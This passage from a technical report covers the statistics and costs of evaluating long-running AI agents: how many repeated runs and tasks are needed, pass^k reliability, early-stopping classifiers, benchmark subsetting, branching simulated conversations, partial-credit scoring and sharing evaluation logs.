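| 3 | $5,400 | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| 6 | $10,800 | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| 20 | $36,000 | 9.2 | 1.4 |

The last column leaves out *B* because a company that wants to know how an agent handles 20 particular jobs doesn't care whether other jobs would have been harder. For that company, six runs per task are much better than one.

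METR wants to measure how agents perform on software tasks in general, and the extra $9,000 does little to improve that estimate. Even with unlimited repeats, the standard error would still be 9.1 points, because the evaluator would have tested only 20 tasks.

The split into thirds is uncertain. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task has a 53% chance of solving it six times out of six, so GPT-5 would probably fail some of the tasks it "always" solved if it ran them more times. Those failures would make *W* larger. But assuming a success rate of exactly half for the middle group gives those tasks the highest possible *W*, so the two errors partly cancel.

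Counting every run as separate evidence can badly understate the uncertainty in a result. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent that made 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, with a different chance of success on each task. The correct standard error for the wider class of tasks was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as if they came from 400 different tasks gave 2.5 points, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is.

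### More repeats or more tasks

New tasks are far more informative than repeated runs for drawing conclusions about a wider class of tasks. With the values above, one run on each of 28 tasks gives about the same standard error as six runs on each of 20 tasks. At $90 a run, the first option costs $2,520 and the second $10,800.

Someone has to write the new tasks, however, and often pay people to attempt them. If a new task costs *F* and a run costs *c*, the number of repeats that gives the smallest error for a fixed budget is

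*k* = √[(*W*/*B*) × (*F*/*c*)]

At the Google wage used earlier, 17 hours of writing and one two-hour human attempt cost about $2,750. If an evaluator uses the task for ten agents, the cost is $275 for each. The best number of repeats is then:

| Cost per run | New tasks for one agent | New tasks shared by ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 26 | 8 |
| $90 | 4 | 1 |
| $397 | 2 | 1 |

Repeating runs is a good use of money when runs are cheap and tasks are expensive to write, but when each run costs hundreds of dollars, adding more tasks is usually better. Long tasks probably take more than 17 hours to write, which would somewhat raise the run cost at which adding tasks becomes the better choice.

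The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of their class. Milletarì and Kundu point out that evaluators often choose tasks deliberately, and repeating the trials cannot correct an unrepresentative selection.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs of each pairing of coding agent and model on a single task. That many runs give a good measure of how much results vary on that task, but they don't show whether results vary as much on other tasks.

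Benchmarks with long runs tend to have few tasks, so the score from a single pass is uncertain. A score near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 5.7 points on the 77 tasks of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.1% on the terminal tasks, which is consistent with a score between about 37% and 59% on similar tasks. A second pass would cost $30,581, and if Astra's results vary from pass to pass as GPT-5's do, it would reduce the standard error only from 5.7 to 5.2 points.

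### How much results vary in practice

The largest measurement of *W* for coding agents comes from Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of 12 set-ups, combining three open-weight models (models that anyone can download), two scaffolds and two temperatures. The 60,000 runs would have cost $120,000 at $2 each, but they hosted two of the three models themselves.

Within each set-up, the best of the ten passes scored between 2.2 and 6.0 points higher than the worst. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%. A team that published only its best pass would seem to have improved on a team that published only its worst, even though both had tested the same agent.

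Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores more stable, and it reduced DeepSWE-preview's average in that scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%. Evaluators who do this to save money on repeated runs may therefore measure a weaker agent.

The standard deviation between passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. On 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points means *W* is about 0.11, slightly higher than in the GPT-5 example. *W* is half the share of tasks whose result changes between two runs, so it is about 0.06 for the *WatchPoint* data.

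*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against applying the SWE-bench figures to other tasks and models. This warning clearly applies to current models. An agent that solves 97% of the tasks has a *W* of at most 0.03, so its score on this benchmark should vary by less than 0.8 points between passes. Results vary most on tasks that an agent solves about half the time, and evaluators need such tasks to find the limits of a strong model.

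An agent's average score can stay steady across repeated runs while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of an agent using the model GLM-5.1 on 32 test scenarios. The overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the agent had mixed results on 16 of the scenarios. It passed 15 every time and failed one every time.

A small number of repeats also gives a poor estimate of how much results vary between runs. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) compares three software-repair agents over five passes, using only 50 tasks because of budget constraints. The standard deviations were 2.0, 2.2 and 3.4 points, and the study cites the 2.0 as evidence that its own agent is the most stable. But a standard deviation calculated from five values is typically off by about a third, so 2.0 and 2.2 are effectively the same.

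It isn't clear whether longer runs vary more. Bjarnason and colleagues expect them to, since runs usually diverge within the first 1% of their tokens and a longer run leaves more time for the differences to grow. They didn't test this, and their scaffolds never compacted the history, although most long runs need compaction. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found that results varied most on complex tasks that involve several applications.

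In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of a set of customer-service and information-finding tasks. As the information-finding tasks got harder, some models became less consistent and others more so. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so very hard tasks can produce stable scores.

Rabanser and colleagues found that, for most models, costs and other resource use varied more between runs on harder tasks. Multiplying the cost of one long run by six may therefore give an estimate far from the actual cost of six runs.

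### The price of telling two agents apart

Evaluators often want to know which of two agents is better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the standard statistics of such comparisons to language models. If the agents' true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent runs each one needs is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 reflects two common choices. The evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power), and a 5% chance of reporting one if the agents are equally good. Telling 50% from 60% takes 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 runs per agent:

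| Success rates to tell apart | Runs per agent | Cost per agent at $2 a run | Cost per agent at $90 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 91 | $182 | $8,190 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | $770 | $34,650 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 | $3,124 | $140,580 |
| 50% and 52% | 9,804 | $19,608 | $882,360 |

At GPT-6 Astra's $397 per terminal run, detecting even a 10-point difference between two agents would cost about $153,000 for one agent, and twice as much to test both. Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the cost, so a comparison that is routine with cheap runs can be unaffordable with long ones.

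"Independent" here means one run on each of 385 different tasks, and few long benchmarks have that many. If the evaluator cares only about a fixed set of tasks, repeated runs on those tasks are enough. With the *W* from the GPT-5 example, each agent would need about 131 runs to show a 10-point difference. Seven runs on each of 20 tasks would be enough, and would cost $12,600 per agent at $90 a run.

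Bjarnason and colleagues' estimates are also for a fixed set of tasks. With the median variation they measured, detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine passes per agent, or 4,500 runs, which cost $9,000 at $2 each. Detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 passes, or 18,000 runs, which cost $36,000. The number of passes needed to detect a 1-point improvement ranges from eight with the lowest variation they observed to 51 with the highest.

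Comparing the agents task by task can reduce these numbers, because a task that is hard for one agent is often hard for the other. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on 98 retail tasks. The two average scores had standard errors of about 4 points each, which would be too large to detect the 3.9-point improvement if the scores came from separate sets of tasks. The standard error of the task-by-task difference was 0.8 points.

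Hugging Face estimates that running the first round of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000, and that doing the same for a full PaperBench evaluation of one agent would raise its cost from $9,500 to more than $75,000. These estimates assume that every run costs as much as the first. This is roughly right for tokens and machines, but the benchmark only has to be set up once.

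Whether the extra $280,000 would be well spent depends on whether the aim is to measure performance on the benchmark's own tasks or on the wider class of tasks. On a 50-task benchmark with GPT-5's mix of results, eight repeats would cut the standard error from 4.1 to 1.4 points for those 50 tasks, but only from 7.1 to 6.0 points for the wider class.

### Succeeding every time

A company that lets an agent process refunds without supervision needs it to succeed every time, so an average score isn't enough. Researchers measure this reliability with *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks. A more lenient measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that it succeeds on at least one of the *k* runs.

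If GPT-5 always solves a third of the tasks, always fails another third, and has a 50% chance on each of the rest, it will solve 66% of the tasks at least once in six runs and 34% every time. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average score, but would solve 98% at least once and fewer than 2% every time. A buyer therefore can't tell from the average alone which tasks are safe to hand over.

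*ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of planning and optimisation problems, reports both measures for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code. The table compares its results with those of two other studies:

| Source | Agent | Repeats | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Devstral-2 | 5 | 76% | 49% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | DeepSWE-preview | 5 | 53% | 16% |
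| *SWE-Doctor* | SWE-Doctor with GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 70% | 40% |
| *SWE-Doctor* | mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4-mini | 5 | 58% | 24% |
| *ORAgentBench* | DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | 3 | 44% | 13% |

*SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark, also found that scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed on all three runs instead of at least one.

Stronger models aren't reliably more consistent across repeated attempts. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in every model they tested, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, GPT-6 Astra solved every task in one group either on all three attempts or on none. In another group, 11 of the 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts.

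Measuring *pass^k* takes at least *k* runs of every task. On the terminal benchmark, eight runs per task with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $245,000.

Running a task more than *k* times improves the estimate of an agent's chance of *k* successes in a row, but evaluators have to combine the runs correctly. Suppose an agent solves a task in five of six runs, and the evaluator wants the chance of three successes in a row. Cubing 5/6 gives 58%, but this method overestimates on average because chance variation in the measured rate inflates its cube. An unbiased estimate is the share of all possible groups of three runs that contain only successes. Here that is 10 of 20 groups, or 50%.

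A perfect score over a few runs is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent with a true success rate of 61% still has about a 5% chance of succeeding in six out of six runs. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on one task, an evaluator would need 299 successes in a row, which would cost about $27,000 at $90 a run. METR doesn't report a time horizon at 99% reliability, partly because measuring one would require many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short.

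### How long the repeats take

An evaluator can start all the repeats at once, so they don't have to take longer than a single run. It takes 48 days to do 385 three-hour runs one after another, but 12 hours to do them in batches of 100. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of rented machines in parallel to cut their evaluations from weeks to hours.

One obstacle is the provider's rate limit, which caps how many tokens a customer can use per minute. An average run on the terminal benchmark used 27 million tokens, which is 150,000 a minute if the run lasted the full three hours. A hypothetical limit of 2 million tokens a minute would allow 13 such runs at a time, and the 385 runs would take almost four days.

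Hitting the rate limit can affect the results as well as the schedule. Kapoor and colleagues warn that rate-limit errors distort their data on how long agents take. If waiting counts toward a task's time limit, the agent may also fail tasks it would otherwise have solved.

Hardware is a tighter constraint when the agent trains models. One pass through MLE-bench can take 1,800 GPU-hours, or 7.5 days on ten GPUs. The 16 passes that Chan and colleagues made with their best agent would take up to 120 days on the same ten GPUs. Renting 100 GPUs would shorten this to 12 days at the same total price, if that many are available.

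An evaluation takes at least as long as its longest run, however much hardware is available. METR's attempts to speed up model training could each last five days on 32 H100s, so six simultaneous repeats for one model would need 192 H100s and a budget of up to $60,000.

Starting all the runs at once also makes mistakes expensive. Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after a costly set of evaluations that one scaffold's instructions contained examples from the test, and they had to discard the results. If they had run eight repeats at once, they would have wasted eight times as much money. Fixing such mistakes is one reason METR's evaluations take at least a week instead of a day.

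Spreading repeats over several weeks would catch such mistakes earlier, but the model may change between runs. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model with a different version under the same name, without telling customers. The later runs may then come from a different agent, and the evaluator could mistake the change for ordinary variation between runs.

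## Ways to spend less, and what they give up

Evaluators can save money by stopping runs early, using fewer tasks, starting several runs from a shared beginning, scoring partial progress or reusing results others have paid for. Several of these methods rely on results from older agents, which is a problem for the most expensive evaluations because they test new, stronger models on tasks that take many hours.

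### Stopping a run when its result looks certain

An agent often solves a task well before its run ends. Shi and colleagues describe a 45-step software repair in which the agent made its only change to the source code at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps testing. The change was correct, so stopping there would have given the same score in about half the steps.

Their system, EarlyEval, learns to recognise such moments from other agents' runs on the same benchmark. Each training example is the part of a past run up to a given step, labelled with the whole run's final result. A 45-step run gives 46 examples, including one from before the first step. Examples from longer runs count for less, so every run has the same total weight in training.

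EarlyEval describes each partial run with several hundred features, such as how often the agent has edited files, how many steps have passed since the last error and whether it keeps repeating a command. Other features represent the text of the task, the commands and their output. If the benchmark has published solutions, EarlyEval also checks how much the agent's work overlaps with them.

EarlyEval trains two classifiers, each made of many small decision trees, on these examples. One estimates the chance that a run will succeed, and the other the chance that it will fail. When a new agent runs, both estimates are updated after every step, and updating them takes less than a millisecond. If either estimate reaches a set threshold, such as 95%, EarlyEval ends the run and records the predicted result as the score.

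To test this, Shi and colleagues held out one agent at a time and trained the classifiers on the others. On Terminal-Bench, they also removed either all runs with the same model or all runs with the same scaffold. Toolathlon, in the last row, tests how agents use software tools:

| Benchmark | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Output tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
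| SWE-bench Verified | 26% | 33% | 29% | 1.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unseen model | 25% | 43% | 28% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, unseen scaffold | 18% | 29% | 17% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon | 23% | 44% | 29% | 0.9 points |

Stopping a run early cuts a larger share of its input tokens than of its steps, because the last calls resend the longest histories.

On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped 35% of runs early and correctly predicted the results of 95% of those. That is about nine wrong results per 500 tasks, some of which cancel out. Only three of the 16 agents changed rank, each by one place. On Terminal-Bench with unseen models, 41% of agents changed rank, but the rankings with and without early stopping were still very similar (a correlation of 0.96).

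A lower threshold saves more but increases the error. Lowering it from 95% to 75% on SWE-bench Verified would save 82% of input tokens but raise the average error to 4.1 points. Shi and colleagues chose the thresholds in the table after seeing how large the errors were, so an evaluator choosing one in advance may do somewhat worse.

### Do the predictions hold for a stronger model?

The classifiers recognise failure better than success. On Terminal-Bench with an unseen scaffold, the success classifier was right only 69% of the time at a threshold of 85%, so it was overconfident. On Toolathlon, it never reached the chosen threshold. Shi and colleagues therefore used only the failure classifier to rank agents on these two benchmarks.

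Using only the failure classifier biases scores downward, because its mistakes can turn a success into a failure but never the reverse. Strong agents can lose more because they have more successes. With unseen models on Terminal-Bench, agents lost 2.0 points on average, but OpenHands with Claude Opus 4.5, one of the three best agents, lost 4.6.

The loss could matter much more on hard tasks. In that test, the failure classifier stopped 19% of runs, and about 11% of those would have succeeded, so the lost successes were about 2% of all runs. At that rate, an agent that solves half of its tasks would lose 4% of its successes, while one that solves only 5% of a set of very hard tasks would lose 40%.

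A new model may also succeed in ways that the training data doesn't cover. If no older agent solved a task, every example of that task in the training data is a failure. The classifiers seem to depend more on the agent's behaviour than on recognising particular tasks, since removing the task description hardly changed the results on SWE-bench Verified. But a stronger model may recover from a string of errors that would have made an older one fail.

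Runs that succeed late, which AISI found at large token budgets, are probably the most likely to be mistaken for failures. Decision trees can't extrapolate, so they treat a run at step 2,000 much like the longest runs in their training data, many of which probably failed. Shi and colleagues didn't test EarlyEval on tasks that take many hours.

An evaluator can measure this problem by picking a random fifth of the runs that EarlyEval would stop and letting them finish. If three of them succeed, about 12 of the runs that were stopped would probably have succeeded too. This check gives up a fifth of the savings and is imprecise when successes are rare.

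How much it matters to stop a run that would have succeeded depends on why someone is running the agent. *StopLoss* (2026), which also trains a system to predict failure, measures the cost per retained solve, including the cost of monitoring and the successes lost. Suppose 100 runs cost $90 each and 50 succeed, for $180 per success. If early stopping saves 30% and loses two successes, the cost falls to about $131 per success. That is a good deal for a company that wants work done, but an evaluator would report a success rate of 48% instead of 50%.

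### Running fewer tasks

An evaluator can also leave out tasks that nearly every agent solves or nearly every agent fails, since they do little to show which agent is better. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Franck Ndzomga proposes keeping only the tasks that past agents solved 30–70% of the time.

The reasoning comes from *item response theory*, which test designers use to choose exam questions. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of solving it. The information is highest when *p* is 50%. At 30% or 70% it is 84% of the maximum, but at 5% it is 19%.

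On seven benchmarks, this rule removed 44–70% of the tasks, making the benchmarks 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller. (Hugging Face gives the reduction as 2 to 3.5 times.) The rankings stayed close to those from the full benchmarks, with an average correlation of at least 0.90 on each benchmark and a minimum of 0.87 in any single test. SciCode was an exception because only four of its 65 tasks were in the right range.

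The money saved is probably less than the number of tasks suggests. Ndzomga assumed that costs fall in proportion to the number of tasks, but Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, found that tasks of medium difficulty cost more than average. They compared ways of choosing 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using recorded results from 13 agents. These are the medians:

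| Tasks used | Cost | Error in the score | Failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | $45 | 3.3 points | 27 |
| Spread across categories | $47 | 1.8 points | 29 |
| Closest to a 50% past success rate | $63 | 12.6 points | 40 |
| Hardest, as judged by a language model | $80 | 25.8 points | 53 |
| All 500 tasks | $225 | None | 136 |

Medium-difficulty tasks gave a poor estimate of the overall score because they are harder than most tasks in this benchmark. This doesn't contradict Ndzomga, who recommends either using such tasks only for rankings or adjusting the scores statistically.

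The Category Partition method groups tasks by features such as the software project and the length of the description, then takes one from each group in turn. It needs no past results, so it is more suitable for a new model. But on a set of programming-contest problems, it missed the true score by 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for choosing tasks at random.

Choosing the hardest tasks finds almost twice as many failures as choosing at random, but it only slightly lowers the cost of finding each one, from $1.65 to about $1.50. It is mainly useful when the evaluator has limited time to run tasks.

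The medium-difficulty rule doesn't work well for a much stronger model, which may solve nearly all the tasks that older agents solved half the time. The rule also removes tasks that could show the model's new abilities. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark after a large jump in capability. The method also needs five to fifteen agents that have already completed the full benchmark. At $90 a run, ten agents on 77 tasks would cost about $69,000, unless their results are already published.

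### Why long runs compress so little

Question-and-answer tests can shrink far more. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the computation for HELM, a large set of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 with almost no change in the ranking. Others reduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

Agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks. A hundredfold cut would leave less than one of the 77 tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0. Even a fivefold cut causes large errors on a benchmark of that size. Asgari and colleagues found that estimating an agent's score from a random fifth of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks gave an error of 7.7 points, compared with 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified.

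One agent task is also a poor substitute for another. In Ndzomga's data, the average correlation between agents' results on two tasks was between 0.03 and 0.30, depending on the benchmark. Results depend on the scaffold too, so a selection of tasks that works for one set of agents may not work for another. Each remaining task still requires a full run, which may cost $90 or more.

Hugging Face estimates that the cost of benchmarks that involve training models can be cut by a factor of about one, meaning no saving, because no general method exists. An evaluator could still run only some of MLE-bench's 75 competitions, but nobody seems to have tested how well a smaller set would preserve the ranking of agents.

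### Branching from a shared beginning

Repeated runs of a task often begin similarly. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes DIVERT, a system that saves money by reusing these beginnings when it tests customer-service agents in conversations with a simulated user.

DIVERT runs some conversations to the end and saves a snapshot before each of the user's turns. The snapshot includes the conversation, the agent's memory and the state of the databases the agent can change. A language model then picks the turn where a different reply from the user would change the agent's behaviour most. DIVERT generates three alternative replies, chooses the one least like the original and continues the conversation from that turn.

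A branched conversation used 19.6% fewer agent tokens than a complete one. Including the cost of choosing and writing the new replies, the total saving was about 16%. When Nakash and colleagues replaced four of the 12 complete conversations per task with branches, they found 16.2 failures per 100,000 agent tokens instead of 13.6.

Branching doesn't necessarily save more on longer runs, because the early steps it skips cost less than later ones. In the 400-step example, the first 200 steps account for about $13 of the $46 cost, so branching halfway would skip half the steps but save less than 30%.

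Branches also give less information than independent runs. If the agent misunderstands the task before the branch point, every branch inherits the mistake. Repeated coding runs usually diverge very early, so branches that start halfway would miss much of the variation between runs.

DIVERT doesn't measure an ordinary success rate either, because it changes the user's replies to challenge the agent. The simulated user may also cause some of the failures. A judge model classified about a quarter of user messages in the airline tasks as not serving the task's purpose, with or without branching.

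Branching doesn't depend on data from older agents, so it could work with a new model. But most long coding and research tasks have no user whose replies an evaluator could change. A snapshot of such a task would also have to include running programs or a partly trained model. Nakash and colleagues tested only short conversations of about 5,800 tokens and left branching on tool results to future work.

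### Scoring how far the agent got

Pass-or-fail scoring gives a run that nearly solved the task the same score as one that achieved nothing. A *continuous score*, such as the 0-to-1 scale that Li and colleagues used for research tasks, records partial progress and can reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs.

Suppose the quality of an agent's work varies between runs along a bell curve, and a run passes if its quality is above a certain level. If two agents' curves have the same width, these are the numbers of runs needed to tell the agents apart, with the same 80% power and 5% error rate as before:

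| Pass rates to tell apart | Runs per agent, pass or fail | Runs per agent, continuous score | Saving per agent at $90 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 245 | $12,600 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 119 | $28,170 |

Continuous scores help most on hard tasks, where nearly every run fails and a pass-or-fail score hides most of the differences between them. They also don't require past results, so they suit a new, stronger model better than early stopping or choosing tasks by past success. Some scales, such as the speed of a program, also have no maximum score for a model to reach.

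The saving depends on whether partial credit reflects real progress. An agent may collect points for the easy parts of a task and never manage the part that matters. Scores on PaperBench Code-Dev correlate only weakly with scores on the full benchmark, which illustrates this risk. Some tasks, such as a mathematical proof that a checker either accepts or rejects, have no natural partial score.

Detailed scoring can also be expensive. Grading the 119 runs at PaperBench's $66 per submission would cost $7,854, which would reduce the saving in the second row from $28,170 to about $20,300. If the runs were cheaper, the same grading cost would use up nearly all of the saving.

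### Publishing the logs

Different groups often pay for the same evaluation. Hugging Face describes an AI company running a benchmark, a university repeating part of it, an auditor testing the same models and a journalist checking the results. If the company published its full logs, the others could spend their money on something new.

Research on cutting evaluation costs already depends on published results. Asgari and colleagues compared their selection methods without running any agents, and Shi and colleagues trained EarlyEval on more than 21,000 published runs. At $90 each, those runs would have cost about $1.9 million.

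Logs are often hard to reuse because each benchmark stores them differently. The Every Eval Ever project provides a common format and tools for converting existing logs. Ndzomga asks benchmark operators only for a single table that lists the agent, task, result, scaffold, model and date for each run. This table is enough to choose tasks by past success, but training a system like EarlyEval requires the full record of each run.

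Using every result twice halves the cost, and by Hugging Face's figures, choosing fewer agent benchmark tasks reduces it by a factor of 2 to 3.5. So, for agent benchmarks, Hugging Face seems to overstate the savings from reuse when it argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined.

Evaluators can share less when their tasks are private, as many of METR's are, because a full log usually reveals the task and sometimes the solution. AI companies could then train on the log, deliberately or not, and the task would no longer be a fair test.

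An evaluator can publish results, token counts and costs without the text of the logs. Other researchers could use these to recalculate prices or choose tasks, but not to look for cheating. The evaluator could also give a few trusted groups access to the full logs, though each group adds to the risk of a leak.

Shared logs don't make the first evaluation of a new model cheaper, because someone has to pay for those runs before anyone else can reuse them.

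### One budget before and after the savings

Suppose an evaluator wants to test a new, stronger model on 100 long tasks, with three runs per task. The tasks fall into three groups according to how often older agents solved them:

- 40 hard tasks (less than 30% of the time), at $120 a run
- 40 medium tasks (30–70% of the time), at $80 a run
- 20 easy tasks (more than 70% of the time), at $40 a run

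These prices include hardware, simple grading and the discount for cached input. We assume that early stopping saves 30% of the cost of the medium tasks, that detailed grading adds $66 per run, and that the evaluator can train the early-stopping classifiers on free public logs. We leave out branching because the tasks have no simulated user.

| Tasks | Full evaluation | Largest savings | Savings suited to a stronger model |
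|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Three runs each, $14,400 | Not run | One run each with detailed grading, $7,440 |
| Medium | Three runs each, $9,600 | Three runs each with early stopping, $6,720 | The same, but a fifth of stopped runs continue, $7,296 |
| Easy | Three runs each, $2,400 | Not run | One run each, $800 |
| Total | $26,400 | $6,720 | $15,536 |

The largest savings cut the bill by 75%, but they could hide the improvement that the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose the new model solves 95% of the easy tasks, 90% of the medium ones and 20% of the hard ones, for a total score of 63%. A rival has the same results on the easy and medium tasks but solves only 10% of the hard ones, for a total score of 59%. The $6,720 evaluation would show no real difference between them.

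The more cautious plan saves 41% and still covers the hard tasks. At success rates of 10–20%, one run with a continuous score gives roughly as much information as two or three pass-or-fail runs. But a single run per task can't show how consistently the model solves it. If the hard tasks have no meaningful partial scores, the evaluator would need all three runs, which would bring the total to $22,496 and reduce the saving to 15%.

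The $6,720 plan makes more sense for a team that is testing small changes to an existing agent and already knows which tasks are hard for that agent. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for this kind of repeated testing, but advise running agents to completion for any score that others will cite.
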